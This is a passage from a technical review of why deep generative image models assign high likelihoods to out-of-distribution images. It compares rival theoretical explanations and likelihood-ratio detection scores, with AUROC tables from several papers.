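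Where high-level information sits may also depend on the encoder's design. Some hierarchical VAEs compute the top layer directly from the image and then work downwards. Havtorn and colleagues instead connect lower layers to higher ones, and they suspect that this helps the top layers learn semantic features. They leave open whether the first design prevents the top layers from learning such features.

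As with Glow, finding the more semantic layers was not enough to produce a reliable detector. With the two lowest layers replaced, the AUROC was 71.2% for clothing against digits and 69.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because the scores for the two datasets in each pair still overlapped heavily. The score still measures how well the decoder's output matches the image pixel by pixel, so an unusual pattern on a familiar shirt can be penalised as much as an unfamiliar object. The colour scores in the last column are far above the 8 bits per dimension of uniform guessing, so the redrawn images match the originals very poorly, even for CIFAR-10.

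## Theory and rival explanations

The low-level argument is based on what images look like and what networks learn easily. Several other explanations of the reversed ranking would predict it even for data that aren't images, because these explanations rely on general properties of probability densities. Most of the rival explanations are compatible with the low-level argument, and a few give a reason for one of its premises. They differ on whether a better model would fix the problem.

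### Entropy

The *entropy* H(p) of a distribution p is the average of −log p(x) over samples x from p, and measures how unpredictable those samples are. The *KL divergence* KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over samples x from q. It measures how much worse p predicts samples from q than q does, and is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model has learned the training distribution p perfectly. Its average log-likelihood on new samples from p is −H(p). Its average on samples from another distribution q is

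E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The OOD samples therefore have the higher average likelihood whenever

H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p)

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this inequality to explain the reversed rankings. A detector relies on the KL term, which lowers the likelihood of samples that the model predicts badly. If the OOD samples are predictable enough, their low entropy outweighs that penalty.

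A pair of Gaussians shows how large the effect can be. Let p be a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let q be the same except that each value has a variance of 0.5. The log-density under p is −½‖x‖² plus a constant. The squared length ‖x‖² averages 3,072 for samples from p and 1,536 for samples from q, so the average log-density under p is 768 nats higher for samples from q. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) In the inequality, this difference is the 1,065 nats by which q's entropy is lower than p's, minus the KL divergence of 297 nats.

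A higher average log-likelihood for OOD samples doesn't guarantee that most of them score higher than most in-distribution samples, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound from Chebyshev's inequality. If μ is the gap between the two average log-likelihoods and σ² is the sum of the two variances, a random OOD sample has a higher log-likelihood than a random in-distribution one with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, σ² is 1,920, so the probability is at least 99.7%. A perfect model would therefore have an AUROC of at most 0.3% in this example, far worse than Glow's 8.8% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

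The samples in this example have no neighbouring pixels, edges or content, so a reversed ranking alone can't prove the low-level argument. Better evidence comes from experiments that separate low-level features from content, such as those that exchange Fourier amplitudes and phases.

The entropy account supports one premise of the low-level argument, that low-level features make up most of the likelihood. Most of what is unpredictable in a photograph is fine detail, so differences in entropy between image datasets are mostly differences in fine detail.

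The decomposition also holds for an imperfect model if the model's density replaces p in the KL term. But it is then an identity, so it is consistent with any ranking. Finding out which term is responsible requires measuring the terms. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

In the Glow results from Nalisnick and colleagues, house numbers from SVHN score about a third of a bit per dimension higher under the model trained on CIFAR-10 than under the one trained on SVHN. No model's average score can be lower than the entropy of the data, so the KL divergence between the SVHN data and the CIFAR-10 model is at least that large, or about 1,000 bits per image. That would be plenty for a detector if the two datasets were equally unpredictable, but each model's score on its own dataset suggests an entropy gap of about 1.4 bits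 per dimension, roughly four times this minimum divergence.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by changing the entropy of the OOD images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and left the in-distribution images clean. AUROC rose steadily as the noise got stronger. It was close to 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels.

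They also proved a lower bound on how far the average log-likelihood of familiar data exceeds that of noisy OOD data:

(d/2) log(e^(2H(q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(p) − KL(p‖p_θ)

Here d is the number of dimensions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p_θ is the model's density. The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy data, and it grows with σ.

However, the experiment says little about what the flow had learned, because no model can predict independent noise. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise alone requires an average of at least

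½ log₂(2πe × 2.56²) = 3.40 bits per dimension

That is about what Glow needs for a CIFAR-10 image, so the averages had to move close together or switch order. The low-level argument would predict the same outcome, since noise also makes a smooth image rough.

Kim and Yoon turned this effect into a detector. It uses an image classifier to measure how much a test image resembles the training images, and adds stronger noise to images that resemble them less. It then computes the likelihood under a residual flow, which uses invertible residual networks instead of coupling layers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 99.2%, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary likelihood.

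A version that discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise reached 99.4%. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not content, is the main influence on a flow's likelihoods. But the similarity measure alone, with no flow, reached 99.5%. In the noise-only version, the flow measured only how strong the noise was, and all the information about the image came from the classifier.

Another of their experiments shows that entropy alone does not explain the likelihoods. When they scored pure noise of increasing strength, the flow trained on CelebA began to reject it at about the same strength as the flow trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than those trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's, so they suggest that the KL term explains the difference.

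### Variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed a more specific account in 2018. They assumed that the training data p and the OOD data q have the same mean x₀, and approximated the log-density near x₀ by a quadratic function. The difference between the average log-likelihoods is then

E_q[log p_θ(x)] − E_p[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p_θ(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. ∇² log p_θ contains the second derivatives of the log-density, which describe its curvature. If the log-density falls in every direction from x₀, the dataset that clusters more tightly around x₀ has a higher average log-density.

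The approximation is exact for the Gaussian example above. The curvature is −1 and the variance difference is −0.5 in each of the 3,072 dimensions, which again gives 768 nats.

For a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers can shift pixels but not scale them, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the formula for SVHN and CIFAR-10 to

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. The α values depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent distribution. Since squares can't be negative, SVHN should score at least as high as CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The account also fits their ImageNet results. ImageNet has the highest variance of these datasets, and images from the others scored higher under a model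 trained on ImageNet.

The explanation based on pixel variance competes with the low-level argument, because a pixel's variance across a dataset does not show whether its neighbours predict it. Both accounts predict that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood, as Nalisnick and colleagues found.

Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding very faint Gaussian noise to SVHN. The noise raised the variance of SVHN's pixel values only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, compared with 0.06262 for CIFAR-10. If variance explained the gap between the two datasets' scores under Glow, the gap should have barely changed. Instead, the noisy SVHN images scored below CIFAR-10.

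Lu and colleagues give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change they report fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or 1.6 brightness levels. Noise of that strength is nearly invisible, but encoding the noisy images takes at least 2.76 bits per dimension with any model, more than Glow used for the clean house numbers. The noise has a large effect because it hides the small differences between neighbouring pixels that make a smooth image predictable.

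The test doesn't contradict the algebra, which applies only to constant-volume flows and only near the mean. But it shows that variance can't explain the reversed ranking in general. Local predictability is consistent with both the contrast experiment and the noise test.

### Typical sets

In high dimensions, the most likely point of a distribution can look nothing like its samples. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above the samples' average. Yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from the origin.

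The samples in the shell approximately form the *typical set*, the region that contains nearly all the probability. In 2019 Nalisnick and three colleagues proposed that OOD images can have high likelihoods while lying outside this set. Their *typicality* test therefore looks for likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a single image x, the score is

|log p(x) − average log-likelihood of the training images|

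This works almost perfectly on the Gaussian example. The log-likelihoods of samples from p have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so samples from q, whose log-likelihoods are 768 nats too high, are easy to detect.

The results on photographs are much less consistent. The table gives the AUROCs that Bomatter and colleagues reported for a flow-matching model and those that Kim and Yoon reported for Glow.

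| Trained on | OOD images | Flow matching, likelihood | Flow matching, typicality | Glow, likelihood | Glow, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 8.1% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 12.9% | 73.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The typicality test improves every reversed result but makes the near-chance result for CIFAR-10 against CelebA slightly worse. Bomatter and colleagues explain that the test can fail when the likelihoods of two datasets overlap, especially if those of the OOD images are more concentrated. The faces' likelihoods are then closer to the average for CIFAR-10, the training data, than those of many CIFAR-10 images, so the test scores the faces as more typical than those images.

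The thin shell describes image data such as CIFAR-10 poorly, because log-likelihoods within that dataset differ by thousands of bits. When the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images were ranked together by typicality, the least typical were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

Typicality mostly complements the low-level argument. It explains how images can have high likelihoods and still almost never be sampled, but not why smooth images in particular have high likelihoods. A typicality test also can't separate two datasets that differ only in content if content hardly affects the likelihood, because both will have typical likelihoods.

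### Estimation error

On the typical-set account, an OOD image can have a high density even under a perfect model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disputed this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise their argument, if we assume that the training and OOD distributions don't overlap, a perfect model would give OOD images a density of zero, so the high likelihoods must come from errors in the model.

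Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this objection. If the two distributions have no images in common and the model is perfect, the KL divergence is infinite and the OOD images have an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Real models don't produce such values, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conclude that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

But an error far too small to measure is enough to reverse the ranking. Imagine combining the two Glow models that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN:

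p_mix(x) = (1 − ε) p_CIFAR(x) + ε p_SVHN(x)

A mixture of two models could generate each image with the SVHN model with probability ε and with the CIFAR-10 model otherwise. Its average score on house numbers would be at most the SVHN model's 2.057 plus log₂(1/ε)/3,072 bits per dimension, where lower is better. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, this bound is 3.36, still better than the 3.464 for CIFAR-10 images, even though the mixture would practically never generate a house number. Its score on CIFAR-10 would match the CIFAR-10 model's to more than a thousand decimal places, so no test on CIFAR-10 images could distinguish the two.

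The estimation-error and entropy explanations are therefore less opposed than they seem. A perfect model might give house numbers no density, but a model that assigns them even a tiny total probability can still fail because house numbers have such low entropy.

Kirichenko and colleagues proved a related proposition, that a model can shift density onto OOD images without changing the likelihood of the training images, because that likelihood depends only on the density at the training images. One can take a little probability from a region that contains no training images, such as the region of television static, and concentrate it around any chosen OOD image. The smaller the area that receives it, the higher the density there, with no upper limit.

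The proposition shows that a good training score can't guarantee a good detector, but not that real models put density in such strange places. Kirichenko and colleagues hold that inductive bias determines where the density goes. The low-level argument can therefore be read as a theory of which errors a model makes, namely that it leaves probability on images whose local structure resembles that of the training images.

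### Intrinsic dimension

A geometric account explains why a little leftover probability matters more for simple images. The *local intrinsic dimension* at an image is the number of independent directions in which images can vary around it while remaining plausible under the model. Busy photographs can vary in many directions, while an image of one flat colour can vary in only three if it is to stay flat, one for each colour channel.

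Kamkari and colleagues proposed this account in 2024 in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, OOD images can lie on low-dimensional surfaces that contain negligible probability even though the likelihood there is high. A region's probability is its density times its volume, so a thin enough region can have a huge density but a tiny probability.

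A model can assign very high likelihoods to images that it would practically never generate. In an invented example with pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly flat images can vary by 1 in three directions but by only 0.01 in the other 3,069. This region has a volume of 10⁻⁶¹³⁸. If a model gives the whole region a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the average density there is 10⁵¹³⁸. On the same scale, Glow's score of 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 corresponds to a density of about 10⁴¹⁹⁵, so the nearly flat images would have much higher likelihoods.

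Kamkari and colleagues' detector uses both likelihood and local intrinsic dimension, so it also treats a high likelihood with a low dimension as a sign of OOD data. Estimating the dimension for a flow requires the full matrix of derivatives. Bomatter and colleagues consider this practical for architectures such as Glow but too computationally demanding for modern flow-matching models.

The intrinsic-dimension account supports the low-level argument more than it competes with it. Smooth images have few plausible variations because each pixel largely determines its neighbours, so their low intrinsic dimension and small file size partly reflect the same structure. But intrinsic dimension also applies to data without pixels and, unlike file size alone, relates the high density to a small volume.

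Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that their entropy decomposition doesn't apply directly to models that place all their probability on a low-dimensional surface. Caterini and other colleagues had already found that one such model, trained on FashionMNIST, gave MNIST lower likelihoods than FashionMNIST, as a detector needs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conjecture that these models may be less sensitive to differences in entropy.

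### Dependence on coordinates

Even an exact density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the data, an objection Le Lan and Dinh raised in 2020 in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so a detector would treat 0.2 as the more foreign value. Now record y = x³ instead. This loses no information, because anyone can recover x by taking the cube root. But the density changes to

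p(y) = p(x) / (3x²)

which is 3.33 for the first value and 0.83 for the second. A detector that used y would rank them the other way round, though both densities are perfect and describe the same measurements.

Pixel values are also only one way to describe an image. A nonlinear change in how a camera records brightness would change the images' densities and could change how the images rank. This helps explain why likelihoods computed on learned features can rank images so differently from those computed on pixels.

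The objection is independent of the low-level argument, since it doesn't predict which images will score higher. It also can't explain all the failures. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to images made of 256 discrete brightness levels, and relabelling discrete images one-to-one doesn't change their probabilities. Yet PixelCNN++ ranks images of house numbers above CIFAR-10 images, much as Glow does.

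### Better densities and worse detectors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that likelihood is the wrong quantity for the task. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the training distribution. A model of the training data supplies only the denominator. An image with a low p(x) may have an even lower density under the OOD distribution, in which case it is more likely to be familiar. Unlike p(x), the ratio stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the correction is the same above and below the line.

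In the simplest example, the familiar and OOD data are both one-dimensional and normally distributed with variance 1, but the familiar data have mean 0 and the OOD data have mean 2. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean μ is adjustable. Setting μ to 0 gives the best possible likelihood and an AUROC of 85.5%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the fit gets worse without limit, but the AUROC rises to 92.1%. The perfect model has a lower AUROC because it treats very low values as OOD, although in this example they are nearly always familiar.

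A designer who doesn't know where the OOD data lie couldn't choose such a μ in advance, so the example shows only that fit and detection can conflict. Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real images. They passed ImageNet images through a ResNet-50 classifier and fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, using the means and covariances of the training images. They then gradually replaced the covariances with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The likelihood of ImageNet images fell, but OOD detection improved at every step.

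One possible reason is that a fitted covariance heavily weights directions in which the training features barely vary. A small deviation in such a direction lowers the likelihood a lot, whether or not that direction helps to recognise unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues showed separately that irrelevant feature directions harm a closely related detector.

This experiment used a classifier's features, which describe content much better than pixels do. The conflict between fit and detection therefore doesn't depend on a model's preference for low-level features, and it could remain even if a change of features solved that problem.

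Li and colleagues also trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA. The models with better likelihoods weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. This counts against the estimation-error account if a better average likelihood means a smaller relevant error. But the mixture of two Glow models shows that a model can have the relevant error without a noticeably worse average likelihood.

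### Tabular data

Data without pixels provide another way to compare the accounts. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) applied normalizing flows to 47 tables of measurements, with one case per row. They trained the flows on half of the normal rows and tested them on the other half plus the anomalous rows.

The average AUROC was 85.8%, higher than for any of the 13 other detectors tested. The AUROC was below 60% on five tables and below 50% on only one of them, yeast, where it was 46.5%.

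Kim and colleagues also define a stricter criterion for a "counterintuitive" result. A large share of the other detectors must beat the flow, and every detector that beats it must do so by more than a threshold. No table met this criterion, but it is very hard to meet, because a single detector that barely beats the flow rules a table out. On yeast, seven detectors beat the flow, one of them by only 0.02 percentage points. The raw count of reversed rankings is easier to interpret.

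One of their explanations is that tables have fewer dimensions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a lower bound on the likelihood gap falls in proportion to the number of dimensions when the OOD data have low enough entropy. To test this on images, they used independent component analysis, which represents each image as a combination of roughly independent components, and trained RealNVP on different numbers of these components.

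| Trained on | OOD images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 23.1% | 29.8% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 8.4% | 20.4% | 34.9% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 12.1% | 27.5% | 47.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 85.2% |

With fewer components, the AUROCs moved towards 50% from both sides, but the reversed rankings stayed reversed. Similarly, the reversal in the Gaussian example is much milder with 10 dimensions instead of 3,072, but the AUROC is 14.5%, still far below 50%.

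Low dimension can therefore explain why a reversal is weak, but not why it is absent. For a reversal to be absent, the anomalous rows must usually be no more predictable than the normal ones, or differ from them enough for the KL term to outweigh the entropy gap. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the entropy of the anomalies, so this explanation is an inference.

Their other explanation is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than the pixels of an image. As an indirect measure, they divide a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of values in each example. The ratio is 0.4% for CIFAR-10, 0.2% for SVHN and 1.9% for MNIST, but between 39% and 81% for the four tables they list individually. This agrees with the low-level argument, which attributes the failure to strong local correlations.

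Kim and colleagues add that 82% of the tables where the flow ranked third or lower had a ratio below 50%. Without the corresponding figure for the tables where the flow ranked first or second, this doesn't show that a low ratio harms detection.

The flow also did well on learned image features, with an AUROC of 95.3% on a CIFAR-10 task. Kim and colleagues estimate that these 512 features have an intrinsic dimension of 23, or 4.5% of the total. They emphasise that this ratio is higher than for raw pixels, but it is far lower than for the tables. Weak correlation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, and what the features describe probably matters more.

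In the tables, the plain likelihood beat the typicality test on every overall measure, which is evidence against typicality as a general remedy. A better-fitting architecture didn't reliably help either. Flows built from NICE, a simple design whose layers only shift their inputs, outperformed those built from the more flexible RealNVP.

### Where the predictions differ

Most of the accounts predict high likelihoods for simple images, so further examples of the SVHN reversal do little to distinguish between them. Results from better-fitted models are more informative. The table shows what each account implies on its own.

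| Account | Simple OOD images | Near-OOD images | Better-fitted models | Data other than images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level features | Higher likelihood, if smoothness raises it | Close to chance | Little change unless the model gives more weight to content | Failure where shared local correlations dominate |
| Entropy | Higher likelihood if the entropy gap exceeds the KL divergence | Close to chance if entropies match and the KL divergence is small | Reversal can persist in a perfect model | Reversal where OOD data are much more predictable |
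| Variance | Higher likelihood if they cluster more tightly around the same mean | Close to chance if variances match | No change in a constant-volume flow | Reversal where OOD data have less variance |
| Typical sets | High likelihood, but outside the typical range | Typicality fails if likelihoods overlap | Likelihood can still fail | Larger effect in high dimensions |
| Estimation error | Either ranking, depending on the error | Either ranking, depending on the error | Failure disappears once the leftover probability is small enough | Less failure where the density is easier to learn |
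| Intrinsic dimension | Higher likelihood | No clear advantage for either dataset | Reversal persists while enough probability remains in thin regions | Reversal where OOD data vary in fewer directions |
| Coordinates | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | No guarantee, even from a perfect density | Same problem for all continuous data |
| Wrong objective | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | Detection can improve or get worse | Same problem for all data |

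## Scores designed to cancel low-level features

If low-level features hide what a model has learned about content, subtracting them should reveal it. Several detectors try this by pairing the main model with a second one that is meant to capture only low-level or generic features:

score(x) = log p(x) − log p₂(x)

This is a *likelihood ratio* score, because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. A low score marks an image as OOD, because the main model's likelihood for it is not much higher than the second model's. The detectors differ mainly in where p₂ comes from.

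### A background model trained on damaged images

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts with DNA sequences. An autoregressive model trained on sequences from known bacteria distinguished these from sequences of newly discovered bacteria with an AUROC of only 62.6%. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, so an unfamiliar sequence could get a high likelihood because of its composition alone.

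The paper assumes that an input consists of a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). The second model has the same architecture as the main one but learns from damaged copies of the training data. Each position has a fixed chance, usually between 10% and 20%, of changing to a different random value. This should destroy shapes but preserve the general statistics of the background. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels:

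log p(x) − log p₂(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₂(x_S)

In the earlier invented example, the main model uses 0.1 bits for a black pixel surrounded by black and 5 bits for any other pixel. A second model that predicts equally well, but assigns a 15% probability to each pixel being damaged, uses about 0.33 and 5.20 bits. The differences are 0.23 and 0.20 bits, so black pixels lose almost all their advantage. The remaining score comes from whatever the main model can predict from shapes that the damage has hidden from the second model.

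With PixelCNN++ models, the ratio works well on the standard pairs. Later papers differ slightly in the AUROC they quote from this work for CIFAR-10 against SVHN: 91.2% in Serrà and colleagues, 93.0% in Havtorn and colleagues and 93.1% in Schirrmeister and colleagues.

The amount of damage has to be tuned. The paper tuned it on other OOD images, such as greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 for the SVHN test, and adds that simulated OOD data can be used instead. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* reports that no single way of damaging images works on all datasets.

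### File size as the second model

Serrà and colleagues use a lossless compressor in place of a second network. A compressor that needs L(x) bits for an image corresponds to a model with p₂(x) = 2^(−L(x)). Their score has the opposite sign, so high values mark OOD images:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A plain image has a high likelihood but also a small file, and the two offset each other.

Serrà and colleagues also give S a Bayesian interpretation. If the trained model and the compressor are equally plausible beforehand, S is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the compressor. They expect the compressor to do better than the trained model on unfamiliar images, so one could call an image OOD whenever S is above zero.

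A threshold of zero would, however, accept most of the house numbers in SVHN. Zhang and colleagues report that their PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 needs only 2.13 bits per dimension for SVHN, while FLIF, a modern lossless compressor, needs 2.93, so the average S is 2.13 − 2.93 = −0.80. S can still rank the house numbers correctly, because the average for CIFAR-10 is even lower, at 3.12 − 4.19 = −1.07.

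The choice of compressor matters a great deal. The table gives AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues report for Glow.

| Trained on | OOD images | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 78.7% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 79.4% | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 84.1% | 49.3% | 99.7% |

JPEG2000 is the best of the three on SVHN but no better than guessing on MNIST. A user who doesn't know what the OOD images will look like can't be sure which to choose, although FLIF is the safest option here.

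### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues use a second Glow trained on a million random images from 80 Million Tiny Images. The main model starts from this Glow's weights and continues training on CIFAR-10. The two models therefore share an architecture and much of their training, so most of what they have in common should cancel. The extra training lowers the average score on CIFAR-10 from 3.41 to 3.36 bits per dimension, a drop of about 150 bits per image.

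The ratio raised the AUROC from 8.8% to 93.9% on SVHN and from 69.3% to 89.2% on the scene photographs of LSUN. It also raised the AUROC from 98.3% to 100% with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a case where detection already worked.

Using the same architecture for both models was important. With a Glow as the main model and a PixelCNN++ as the general model, the AUROC on SVHN was only 16.6%. PixelCNN++ predicts CIFAR images much better than Glow does but has a smaller advantage on SVHN's house numbers, so subtracting its log-likelihoods penalises the CIFAR images most. The opposite pairing reached 94.8%, but this is weak evidence that the ratio isolates what the main model learned from CIFAR-10, because the difference between architectures now raises the scores of CIFAR images more than those of SVHN images.

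### The last scale and the outlier loss

Schirrmeister and colleagues' other score needs no second model. It uses only c₃(x), the log-likelihood contribution from Glow's last scale, which contains most of the information specific to the training set.

The score reached an AUROC of 92.9% on SVHN, nearly as good as the ratio's, and 82.8% on LSUN. They recommend it when no suitable general dataset is available. However, the Glow model they tested started from weights trained on Tiny Images, so the results don't show how well the score works without such a dataset.

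Either score can be combined with an *outlier loss*, the penalty that pushes the main model's likelihoods for Tiny Images below those of the general model. For an image x_g from Tiny Images, it is

−λ log σ((log p₂(x_g) − log p(x_g)) / T)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Log-likelihood differences can reach hundreds or thousands, so dividing them by T keeps σ from saturating. Schirrmeister and colleagues set T to 1,000.

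With the outlier loss, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 84.5% for the ratio and 85.4% for the last scale. The plain likelihood of the same model reached 84.9%, so the improvement comes from the outlier loss and the subtraction adds nothing. Also using CIFAR-10 images as outliers for the general model raised the ratio's AUROC to 86.8%. When CIFAR-100 was in-distribution and CIFAR-10 was OOD, the AUROC of this version was only 62.5%.

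### A full model against a local one

Zhang and colleagues divide the likelihood of their full PixelCNN by that of the version limited to nearby pixels. They assume that the full density is proportional to a product of a local and a non-local part:

p_full(x) ∝ p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x)

The log-density of the non-local part is then log p_full(x) − log p_local(x), apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The local model's window has to stay small because, as it grows, the local model approaches the full one and the difference shrinks to zero for every image.

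With CIFAR-10 as the training set, this score reached 96.9% on SVHN and 94.9% on CelebA, compared with 11.3% and 60.2% for the full model's likelihood. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, it reached 100%, compared with 7.4% for the likelihood.

These results support the low-level argument better than those of any other score in this section. Both models learn from the same images, and the local model is designed to capture only local features. It should also cancel local features specific to CIFAR-10, whereas a general model cancels only those that CIFAR-10 shares with other images. Any remaining signal must come mainly from structure that the local model cannot represent, although that structure is not necessarily semantic.

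### Two bounds from one VAE

Havtorn and colleagues obtain both terms from a single hierarchical VAE. Let L₀(x) be the ordinary lower bound on the log-likelihood, and let L_k(x) be the bound when the k lowest layers of latent variables come from the prior instead of the encoder. Their score is the difference, and high values mark OOD images:

score_k(x) = L₀(x) − L_k(x)

A lower bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the latent variables used to compute it and their exact distribution given the image. Write q₀ and q_k for the distributions of latent variables behind the two bounds:

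L₀(x) = log p(x) − KL(q₀ ‖ p(z|x))

L_k(x) = log p(x) − KL(q_k ‖ p(z|x))

Subtracting gives

score_k(x) = KL(q_k ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q₀ ‖ p(z|x))

The log-likelihood of the image cancels exactly, leaving a measure of how much worse the latent variables fit the image when the model predicts the lower layers from the upper ones. Averaging over many samples tightens the ordinary bound and brings the subtracted KL divergence close to zero.

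For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the score reached 96.4% with one sample and 98.4% with 250. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it reached 81.1% with a four-layer model and 89.1% with the ten-layer BIVA.

Although log p(x) cancels, low-level detail still affects the result, because busy images contain detail that the prior can't predict. When only the lowest layer of BIVA is replaced, the average difference is 5.3 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 4.3 for SVHN, which is the wrong order. Replacing two layers corrects the order, with averages of 16.2 for CIFAR-10 and 22.8 for SVHN.

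### Results with CIFAR-10 as the training set

The table collects the AUROCs. A dash means that the source papers give no result.

| Score | Main model | Extra information | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | Glow | None | 8.8% | – | 51.7% |
| Damaged-image ratio | PixelCNN++ | OOD images for tuning | 91.2–93.1% | – | – |
| File size (FLIF) | Glow | General compressor | 95.0% | 86.3% | 73.6% |
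| File size (PNG) | Glow | General compressor | 75.4% | – | 57.3% |
| Tiny Images ratio | Glow | A million varied images | 93.9% | – | 66.8% |
| Tiny Images ratio with outlier loss | Glow | The same images, also used as outliers | 98.6% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Last scale | Glow | None for the score itself | 92.9% | – | 60.0% |
| Last scale with outlier loss | Glow | A million varied images as outliers | 96.4% | 96.6% | 85.4% |
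| Full over local | PixelCNN | None | 96.9% | 94.9% | – |
| Difference of bounds | BIVA | OOD test set for choosing k | 89.1% | – | – |

The PNG row is from Schirrmeister and colleagues, who reimplemented the method. All their Glow models started from weights trained on Tiny Images. The rows come from different papers and architectures, so small differences between them mean little.

Every score fixes the reversed ranking on SVHN. Without the outlier loss, no score does well on CIFAR-100, which differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in content. FLIF has the highest CIFAR-100 result without that loss, 73.6%, but the choice of images for the comparison inflates it.

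### Other reasons a ratio can work

Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that these scores can be justified without the low-level argument. If we knew the true density of the OOD images, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio test would miss the fewest OOD images for any given rate of false alarms. In practice that density is unknown, so each method uses a stand-in, such as a damaged-image model, a compressor or a model of Tiny Images. On this view, the plain likelihood is also a ratio, with a constant as the stand-in.

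On this view, a good AUROC shows only that p₂ resembles the OOD images in the benchmark better than a constant does. A result from Schirrmeister and colleagues fits this well. In their test with four types of brain scan, the AUROC was 53.3% for the plain likelihood, 68.3% for the ratio to a model of Tiny Images, and 78.3% for the ratio to a model trained on all four types, including the OOD ones.

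The likelihood-ratio framework is so broad that it explains little by itself. Zhang and Wischik show that even the entropy of a classifier's predictions can be written as a likelihood ratio with a suitably defined stand-in density, and the same method would work for almost any score. They also propose defining a dataset's semantics as whatever features the stand-in lacks. This avoids having to say what "semantic" means, but it makes the claim that ratios detect semantics true by definition.

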